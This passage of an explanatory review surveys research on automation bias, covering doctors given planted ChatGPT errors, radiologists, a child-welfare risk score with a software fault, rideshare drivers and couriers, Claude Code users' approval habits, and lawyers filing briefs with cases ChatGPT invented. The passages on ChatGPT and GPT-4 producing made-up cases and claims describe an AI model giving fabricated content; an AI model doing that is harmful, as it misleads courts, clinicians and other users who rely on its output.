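The 7.6 points are an average across cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the nudge helped only on the three flawed cases, it raised scores there by about 15 points, or anywhere from 3 to 28. A 15-point gain would be roughly half the 28-point loss estimated from the first trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors. The nudge could also have helped on the other three cases by persuading doctors to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

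The traffic light resembles the "Cargo" sign in the airport model. It lets doctors see at a glance which recommendations to check more closely. The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students, perhaps because it appeared beside every direction, right or wrong. Doctors who rejected a recommendation because of a red light still had to work out the diagnosis themselves.

But the doctors may have shifted some of their reliance from one machine to another. If so, they would do badly when the light was wrong, particularly when it gave an incorrect recommendation a high rating. This could happen more often in practice than in the trial, because other models may find it fairly easy to spot an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer but may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

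### What expertise protects against

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues but still got most of those images wrong. A study of brain scans had a more encouraging result for very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

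There were so few readers that one unusually stubborn expert could have affected the result, but it also has a plausible explanation. Some of the false findings were harmless variations in the shape of a vessel, which someone who has read thousands of scans may recognize at once. The AI's mark also shows the reader where to look, so an experienced reader can easily dismiss a wrong one.

When the AI misses a cancer and marks nothing, even an expert has to search the whole image to find it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined a set of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final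 analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it raised a false alarm.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. This is strong evidence of omission errors, because the same people had seen the same images without the AI. With it, their eyes settled on points in these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These small changes are unlikely to explain the whole drop, so some readers may have looked at a cancer but judged it less suspicious because the AI had not marked it.

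False alarms had the opposite effect. On those 14 normal mammograms, the share that readers correctly passed as normal rose from 21 to 39 percent. On one of them, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it, even though the AI had marked three places. The AI's low scores for those places, 35 and 10 out of 100, may have reassured the readers.

Both results could also be explained by readers becoming more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, since they would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the AI marked. All of them used the AI in the second round, so the order could have contributed. Still, the aneurysm and mammogram studies together suggest that experience helps more against a false finding than against a missed one.

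General medical training seems to offer less protection than knowledge of the particular problem. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors judged a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as not. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors thought it worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, where it did not work for anyone.

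Laypeople in an earlier experiment had made similar judgments. The doctors could see the results, but their medical training could not help them because the disease was made up. DHInsights attributes the mistake to professional laziness, which is unfair because the experiments do not show how hard the doctors tried. The lead researcher, Aranzazu Viñas, instead attributes it to a common tendency to see a causal connection where there is none.

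Medical students can gain the most from an AI's advice, though they have the least knowledge to check it against. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits in a pilot study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (July 2026). The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. The weakest students gained the most.

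The researchers did not plant errors, so some of the 26 may have misunderstood good advice or changed their minds for other reasons. The pilot also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so some weak students might have improved on a second attempt without one, and some strong students might have done worse. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, but it shows that a chatbot can help most students who change their answers and still leave a substantial minority worse off.

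The students also seemed unable to tell whether the AI had helped or hurt their accuracy. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported being influenced by it more than those whose accuracy stayed the same. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5 percent of the time when a decision aid was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence was not related to whether the aid was right. Doctors who double-check only when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

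### Whether AI training helps

Wrong advice lowered the scores of doctors in Qazi's first trial by many points despite their 20 hours of AI training, so such training is not enough to prevent automation bias. The training may still have reduced the bias, but as Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial was trained, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The same is true of the nudge trial and the students' lecture.

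Goddard and colleagues list training, accountability, less prominent advice and a display of the system's confidence among the things that can reduce automation bias. In other fields, training helped Skitka's students when the directions were wrong but didn't help professional crews. Doctors can't learn from a course on AI which of the six recommendations in front of them is wrong. The traffic light was meant to show them, and it improved the scores of doctors who had already had the training.

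Knowing more medicine might help doctors catch wrong advice more than knowing more about AI, but no trial has compared an hour of training in each. Such a trial would need to give the same errors to doctors with no extra training, doctors trained in AI and doctors trained further in the relevant disease. It would also need to count how often each group rejected good advice.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

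The machines in these studies were often wrong. The suggestions were wrong on 30 percent of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set, and the advice contained errors in half of the cases in both of Qazi's trials. Taib's team used mistakes made by a real product but chose the cases so that nearly half contained one. Sánchez objects that these error rates are far higher than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiments show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice but not how much harm it does in practice.

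The objection is right about total harm. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points on the cases it affects, the average loss across all cases is 14 points when half of the advice is wrong, but about half a point when 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong. The benefits of the 49 correct recommendations could easily outweigh that smaller loss.

But the loss from each error might be larger in practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch an error when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. If doctors stopped checking and the loss per error rose from 28 points to 50, the average loss at 1 error in 50 cases would still be only 1 point, but a patient whose case the AI got wrong would be in considerably more danger than the trial suggests.

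Planted errors may also differ from real ones in kind. Researchers can plant an error in a case that the AI had diagnosed correctly and that a doctor might also find easy. A real AI probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult or unusual cases, where doctors are also weakest. But some real mistakes are absurd, and doctors might catch those more easily than a planted error designed to be subtle.

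One way around this is to use a model's own mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment that gave radiologists GPT-4's advice unchanged, including its errors and made-up claims. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five. In Chen's hiring experiment, by contrast, reasoning made people use their own information less well. The results may differ because a radiologist can compare each step with the image.

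Evidence from ordinary care is less alarming than the experiments but harder to interpret. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 10 percent. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment erred more often, but they were rating mammograms, which is a different task, and a clinician can often check a heartbeat in other ways.

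A Swedish trial of breast screening, reported by Sánchez, provides an indirect test of omission errors. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists often overlooked cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screenings in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, and AI-supported reading also found more cancers at screening. The AI may still have led radiologists to miss some cancers, but not enough to cancel out its benefits.

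*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist appointment. To look for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against widespread copying. It is little help in judging whether doctors followed wrong advice, because a few copied errors would hardly change the notes overall.

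Testing doctors at realistic error rates would take many cases. If an AI were wrong 1 percent of the time, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions, the number in Dratsch's experiment. A hospital could collect that many during ordinary work, but it could not ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, and it might not learn for years which suggestions had been wrong.

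Remedies need testing at realistic error rates too. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 90 percent of red lights mark a real error, but in a clinic where 2 percent are wrong, only about 16 percent do. Doctors in that clinic would find nothing wrong after most red lights and might reasonably begin to ignore them.

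## Studies of people using deployed systems at work

Systems used at work sometimes make mistakes, so researchers can study real errors instead of planting them. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a program that scored each report for risk. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, and the county was open about it. This is the closest documented parallel to the Uber airport bug, and in this case there are records of what the program displayed and what the staff did.

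### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The hotline's staff decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. The program used county records to predict whether each child would end up in care outside the home, and whether someone would report the child again. It turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. A score of 18 or more for out-of-home care produced a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still decline to investigate a flagged case if a supervisor approved.

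The fault was in how the program looked up a family's records during a call. Some lookups wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. A few facts also changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, but this probably had less effect on the scores.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the program should have displayed. Most of the displayed scores were correct or very close. If staff had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated the same share of cases at any given displayed score, whether that score was correct, too low or too high.

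| What staff saw | What the program should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score from 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | A flag or no flag (all flagged cases) | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | No flag | 57% |

Among cases with middling scores, staff were about twice as likely to investigate those whose scores were too low. They investigated about the same share of cases that deserved a flag whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for out-of-home care was more than 12 points too low. So there is little sign of omission errors. Staff did worse with unwarranted flags, which they followed more than half the time.

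They still took the program into account, however. In a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the share of cases deserving a flag that were investigated rose from 65 percent before the program was introduced to 77 percent afterward. For all other cases, the share fell from 61 to 49 percent.

The investigators' findings suggest that staff had good reason to override the low scores. Among investigated cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the county opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15 percent of the others.

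Besides the score, the staff had the call itself and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct even when the program had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who had always had a score, would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who never get to practice the task.

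The program gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the program had displayed the records it was using, though they might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the originals. Staff apparently corrected for many wrong scores without realizing the program had a fault. Drivers could have done something similar with the Uber bug, since a driver who knows the way to the terminal can ignore a strange route without wondering why it appeared or reporting it.

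### Did the staff catch the errors?

The study's main weakness is that the fault did not affect cases at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error in a case's score from the case's features. Cases with scores that were too low may therefore have differed from other cases in ways that staff could hear on the phone.

Staff could have produced the first two rows of the table without noticing a single wrong score. This would happen if they never looked at the score and investigated only when the caller described something alarming, and if 60 of 100 calls with too-low scores were alarming, against 30 of 100 other calls. They would not be showing automation bias, but the result would be little evidence about whether people can spot a machine's mistakes. Investigations of high-risk cases jumped after the program arrived, so staff cannot have ignored the score entirely.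 They may have used it but given more weight to the call, which fits the evidence well.

The second paper tried to address this problem by adjusting for the correct score, the month, the type of allegation and the person who took the call. After these adjustments, the odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high when the score was too low as when it was correct. These investigations were also more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an old case. The adjustments can't account for everything a caller said, but the result is hard to explain if staff simply followed the score they saw.

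The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Only 41 cases in the second paper were wrongly flagged. The odds that staff investigated these cases were about 2.4 times the odds for similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. With so few cases, the 57 percent in the table could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction.

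The two papers' findings about these flags can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. The first paper emphasizes that staff resisted unwarranted flags more than flags in general. The second compares cases with unwarranted flags to cases with no flag, which is closer to the comparison needed to establish automation bias. People can be less likely to follow a wrong flag than a right one and still follow it more often than they would have acted on their own.

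Even if the unwarranted flags did lead to unnecessary investigations, excessive trust in the program may not have been the reason. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate a flagged case, but could go ahead without permission. A worker who doubted the flag might have investigated anyway to avoid an argument, particularly if a child could be in danger. The Staten Island driver described a similar worry about complaints.

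People may also respond this way to human mistakes. Both hotline papers cite a study of criminal sentencing in Maryland, where people's arithmetic errors produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offenses, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

### When caseworkers explain a score away

In an experiment, Douglas County, Colorado, randomly assigned child-welfare teams to see a similar score or not, and recorded some of their meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with scores. The teams spent about 12 minutes per report on average.

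Teams with access to the score were supposed to discuss the report first, then consider the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to take no action on a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team decided because of a score of 20 to alert colleagues who were already looking into a separate report about the same child.

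More often, caseworkers found a reason to set aside a score that conflicted with their own judgment. They argued that it put too much weight on old reports, or that it could not reflect a recent divorce or a family's current contact with a social worker. Some of these objections were sound, because the caseworkers had local knowledge that the score lacked. It was based on 460 pieces of information from past records but nothing from the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score.

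Other objections rested on mistakes about the program. Caseworkers sometimes talked as if it used parents' criminal records, which it did not, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. They also never questioned a score that agreed with them. One said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." A team that looks for flaws only in scores it disagrees with will miss the cases where both it and the program are wrong.

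Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the program, which counts against calling this algorithm aversion. The caseworkers may also have been right to overrule it. The score predicted whether a child would leave home within two years, not whether the current report needed an investigation. Even among children with a score of 20, only 35 percent were likely to leave home in that time, so a team that took no action on such a report did not necessarily reject correct advice.

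The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample was small. By a rough calculation from their estimate, the study might have missed an effect that made the odds of an investigation up to three times as high with a score of 20 as with a score of 1. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the larger experiment found that access to scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

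The hiring managers in Chen's experiment also made a decision before seeing the machine's advice, but they agreed with the AI far more readily than the caseworkers did. The caseworkers had discussed each report with colleagues and would have had to reopen the discussion to change their minds. They also had a much better idea of what the machine was missing. Either difference could explain why they kept their original decisions.

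### Drivers and couriers who ignore recommendations

Drivers can have good reason to ignore an app even when its recommendation is correct by the platform's standards. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied a large Asian platform that had begun telling drivers where to find their next passenger. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else.

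The recommendations aimed to make the whole system more efficient, which can cost an individual driver money. Suppose a neighborhood 15 minutes away is short of cars. Sending a driver there would shorten passengers' waits, but the driver might earn more by staying put. A driver who declines to go has rejected advice that helps the platform at the driver's expense, so the share of recommendations that drivers ignore does not measure underreliance.

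Copying other drivers may be sensible too. If twenty experienced drivers stay near a train station at six in the evening, they probably know something about the demand there. But they may also be copying one another, in which case their number is little evidence of demand, as with the line of cars on the muddy road near Denver. On the ridesharing platform, drivers copied their peers less as they gained experience and as the algorithm's recommendations turned out well. Liu, Tang and colleagues report that both experience and good recommendations made drivers more willing to use the algorithm.

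Experience had the opposite effect on workers at a delivery platform in New York City. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 workers completed in a year. Workers chose from a list of all the available orders in their area, some of which were highlighted as recommendations. Newcomers relied heavily on the highlighted orders, while experienced workers increasingly chose others. Workers also became faster and more punctual with practice, especially at stores they already knew.

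The most successful workers had a particularly strong preference for familiar options, but ignoring the recommendations did not necessarily make them better at the job. Knowing a store's layout makes workers faster, whoever suggested the order, and gives them a reason to keep choosing the same store. Some of the most successful workers might have earned even more by trying a recommended store they did not know, but records of the orders they chose can't show whether they would have.

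In interviews for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), several food couriers in China described a similar change in how they used navigation. One said that newcomers need it because "you are not local," but that after a while a glance at the map is enough. All the couriers in the study had come from elsewhere, so they had learned the area on the job. Their accounts fit the airport model's prediction about local knowledge, although giving up navigation is different from catching an error in its advice.

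Workers with local knowledge can also spot errors that they have little power to correct. The delivery service Pathao Parcel tries to give each courier a group of orders from the same area. A courier in *DAIEM* (2025) complained that the algorithm sometimes combined addresses that were far apart, which made the route harder and more expensive to complete. Anyone who knows the city can see this problem, but a courier who needs the money may accept the orders anyway. His delivery record would then look the same as that of a courier who trusted the algorithm.

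Time pressure can make checking almost impossible. Rideshare drivers typically have less than 10 seconds to accept or decline a trip, often while driving, according to *Rideshare Transparency* (2024). A driver who takes longer loses the fare. Drivers told the researchers that the distances, times and locations in these offers were often inaccurate or missing. They can't yet ask the passenger, so they have to rely on memory or accept the risk.

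*On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) notes that most studies of where platforms should send idle drivers assume that the drivers will do as they are told. A platform that plans on this assumption will send too few cars to the places drivers prefer to avoid.

### Why a platform may want drivers to follow its route

Drivers sometimes leave the recommended route for reasons other than correcting a mistake. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) compared taxi and Uber trips in New York City that had the same starting point, destination and time, so that both drivers faced the same traffic. On airport trips where the fare depended on distance, taxi drivers went an average of 7.4 percent farther than Uber drivers. On a 15-mile trip, this would add about 1.1 miles and, at the taxi rates of the time, about $2.80.

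The detours also took longer, and they were worse for passengers from outside the city, who were presumably less likely to notice. The most persuasive evidence comes from 1,892 taxi drivers who took detours in their taxis but stopped after switching to Uber, although they still knew the same streets.

Most Uber drivers used GPS navigation and most taxi drivers did not, but the researchers concluded that this could not explain the gap. They attributed the gap mainly to incentives. An Uber passenger can watch the route on a phone, rate the driver and easily request a refund. Uber adjusted the fare on 1 in 170 trips, most often because of an inefficient route, while only 1 in 6,356 taxi trips led to a complaint. But Uber drivers did take more detours on airport trips when high demand raised their pay per mile.

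Uber supplied data for the study and employed one of its three authors, so it had an interest in the result. But the taxi records are public, and it is unsurprising that drivers who earn more by driving farther sometimes do so.

The monitoring that discourages drivers from padding fares can also discourage them from correcting the app. A passenger who sees the car leave the suggested route can't easily tell whether the driver is avoiding a mistake or increasing the fare. The platform could compare arrival times afterward, but this works only if the app has the right destination. If the airport bug replaced the terminal with the cargo site, Uber's records would have shown that a driver who went to the terminal had missed the destination.

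### What office workers say about checking AI

Much of the checking that office workers do happens in their heads, so for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 workers about it. They collected 936 examples of using tools such as ChatGPT on the job. For each task, participants reported whether they had done any critical thinking, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include setting goals, refining a prompt and checking the answer.

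Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are correlations, so they do not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. A worker may trust the AI with a routine email because it writes such emails well, and may give the email little thought because it needs little, which is sensible under the airport model.

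Some participants said they did not think critically because they lacked time or did not see checking the AI's answer as part of their job. Others said they did not realize that checking was necessary, or did not know enough about the subject to improve the answer. Only some of these reasons are signs of automation bias, because a worker who did not know the subject may have been unable to check the answer.

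Microsoft Research, where most of the survey team works, said in a later summary that people may review AI output less critically when they think a task has low stakes and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. The airport model implies that people should do this, and most people would like to believe they do.

The survey did not test whether anyone had accepted a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues point out that even the finished work would not reliably show whether someone had checked the AI's text, since a person who used it unedited may have read it carefully and decided it was fine. People can also report having checked an answer when they only skimmed it and found that it sounded right.

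Even experts' reports of what they do can differ from what they actually do, as they did for the pilots in Mosier's simulator. The Douglas County transcripts are better evidence than a survey because they record what caseworkers said while they were deciding. One caseworker said that a surprising score "doesn't really actually change my mind," and the decisions mostly support this. But the caseworkers knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more eager to show independent judgment.

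### What field data add and what they lack

People in field studies know their jobs and face real consequences, and the systems they use make errors at realistic rates. In the second hotline paper, 41 of 10,946 reports (about 1 in 270) had an unwarranted flag, while half of the recommendations in Qazi's trials with doctors contained errors. The hotline staff had no reason to expect a trick, and they had months to form habits with the program.

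Nearly 11,000 reports were still not enough to determine whether unwarranted flags misled the staff. Researchers could answer that question in a laboratory with a few dozen people and a few hundred planted errors, if they could be sure that the participants would behave as they do at work.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody may ever learn the right answer. The recalculated hotline score is the one the program should have displayed, but it may still be wrong about the child. Investigations provide better evidence, but only for the families that staff chose to investigate. If staff dismiss a report about a child in danger because the score is low, and nobody reports the child again, the decision will look correct. The hotline data would therefore miss many of the omission errors that matter most.

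Wrong navigation advice is easier to identify because a passenger knows whether the car has reached the terminal. But the field studies of drivers are mostly about recommendations on where to wait or which order to take, and these have no obvious right answer. A driver who stays away from a neighborhood never finds out whether going there would have been better.

Random assignment would help with some of these problems. Douglas County randomly withheld its score from some teams, and any employer introducing a decision aid could do the same for a few months to see how people decide similar cases without it. To find the cases that staff wrongly dismissed, the employer would also have to investigate a random sample of all dismissed cases. A child-welfare agency would therefore have to send investigators to families it had no particular reason to suspect, leaving fewer investigators for the families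 it did suspect.

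## Whether people adapt with experience

Most participants in the laboratory experiments and medical trials used an unfamiliar machine for an hour or two. A driver may use the same app for years, so the results may apply better to new users than to experienced ones.

The optimistic argument is that people learn when to rely on a new technology by using it. At first they have little idea of how often it fails, so some trust it too much and others too little. Then the trusting ones run into errors, and the suspicious ones see that it usually works. Ordinary use may even teach this better than a course could, because it shows people the errors that their particular machine makes in their own work. They don't have to understand the machine to learn this way. A driver can stop following an app to the cargo site without knowing why the app goes there.

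In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) theorize that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and lose that overconfidence as they learn its limits. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled making a similar prediction two years earlier, when a lawyer first made news by citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but by 2025 he called that naive.

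In a television interview, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talked about introducing AI in a way that gives people "time to adapt," and added that "you could imagine us getting that wrong" (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*).

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs five things to be true:

- Users meet the machine's errors.
- They recognize them as the machine's errors.
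- They become warier where the machine tends to be wrong, and only there.
- The machine stays the same for long enough that the lesson remains useful.
- The harm it does in the meantime is tolerable.

The Uber bug fits all five, if the story is accurate. A driver who followed the app to the cargo site would find no terminal there, and the passenger would probably mention it. The driver would know the app was at fault because its route ended at the cargo site. The lesson is narrow, since the driver need only ignore the app on trips to the terminal. The app made the same mistake each time, so one bad trip, which might waste ten minutes, would be enough to prevent the next. The lesson would do no harm even after a fix, because a driver who knows the way loses nothing by ignoring a correct route.

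Drivers would learn much less from a less regular fault. If the app sent one airport trip in 200 to a random wrong address, a driver with four airport trips a week would meet the error about once a year and would learn nothing about where the next error would lead.

Errors can also be hard to trace to a machine. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Someone who mistakes such a response for an ordinary search result may conclude only that the internet is unreliable.

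### Training with failures

If people learn from experiencing errors, then exposing them to errors during training should help. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process while doing several other tasks. An automated system raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some people experienced faults that didn't trigger the alarm. The others were told only that the system might fail.

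People who had experienced the alarm failing to sound were later less complacent about relying on it and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the system's diagnoses no better than the others, and the training did not reduce their commission errors. They had learned about the kind of failure they had met, much as a driver whose app once failed to mention a closed road might start watching for orange signs but still take a wrong turn the app suggested.

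In a related experiment that Bahner and Manzey ran with another colleague, trainees experienced rare failures of an aid that recommended how to deal with faults. They later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. The two results are consistent if people learn to check whatever has failed them before.

The silent-alarm experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. Still, experiencing failures did more than being told about them, which is encouraging because most people experience at least some at work. The lesson was very specific, though, which is less encouraging. If an AI system can fail in many different ways, its users would have to experience many of them before they were prepared.

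People can also learn too broad a lesson from a machine's mistakes. In Dietvorst's experiments, many people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err, though they had no way to reject only some of its forecasts.

Practicing with a machine that doesn't fail seems to do little to reduce complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome it in either novices or experts. This is unsurprising if the machine works well, because each hour without a failure gives people another reason not to check it.

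### Comparing people who know more about AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested their theory in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of those ten rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

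The researchers also asked participants how much they had heard about AI and whether they had programmed or had used an application they recognized as AI, and gave them two quiz questions about AI. The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
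| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

In each row, people with a middle level of experience changed their answers most often. This matches the theory, which predicts that people are wary at first, then overconfident, then more moderate.

But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned. Those with the most AI background may always have been more skeptical, or more confident in their own eyesight. The measure of experience was also weak. Someone who has written code and used a voice assistant may never have noticed a mistake in either, and nobody had used this particular aid before.

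The figures also combine right and wrong recommendations, so they can't show whether the people who knew most about AI relied on it in the right cases.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the academy's members had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, reduces the risk. That may be so, but the academy also selects its students, so a comparison between groups can't separate the effects of training from differences that existed before they enrolled.

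### How experienced users supervise AI agents

Records of people using one system over many sessions address the question more directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software by editing files and running commands. Until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default on most subscription plans, users had to approve each of these actions unless they chose to allow them automatically.

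Anthropic's study of these users, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them the figure was over 40 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a user.)

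Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that people stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to. If so, people are adapting well, checking less overall but choosing better when to check. But the figures could have other explanations. A user who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad command, and so has less need to interrupt. Once users stop approving each action, interrupting is their main way to object, so interruptions could rise even if people objected less often.

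Anthropic also points out, in a passage in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. And people who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent worked well. Anyone who lost a week's work early on may have stopped using it, which is also a way of adapting, but the figures for experienced users don't include those people.

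The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how many errors people missed. If the agent needed stopping in 10 turns out of 100 and users stopped it in 9, they might have stopped it in nine of the turns that needed it, or only in turns that didn't.

Anthropic has since run an experiment that does measure misses. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment where prompts asked them to approve commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

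Within a session, experience seems to have made people worse. Every earlier prompt had been harmless, so testers may have learned that prompts were not worth reading. But fifty harmless commands are weak evidence of safety. By the statistical rule of three, up to 6 percent of commands could still be dangerous, and a single dangerous one can permanently delete data.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed it. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was using the result to explain why it would replace most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful.

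In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so this rate alone doesn't indicate a problem, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of it to "approval fatigue," in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan comes up once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. Users may reject a plan that contains no error, but the difference suggests that they habitually approve commands more because of the prompts than because they generally trust the agent.

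### Invented cases in court

Lawyers should be well placed to learn about AI's mistakes. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and the story was reported worldwide. Made-up citations are also easy to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists.

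Court decisions about invented cases multiplied anyway. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of them. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries involving a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, complained that despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges, the problem "shows no sign of abating."

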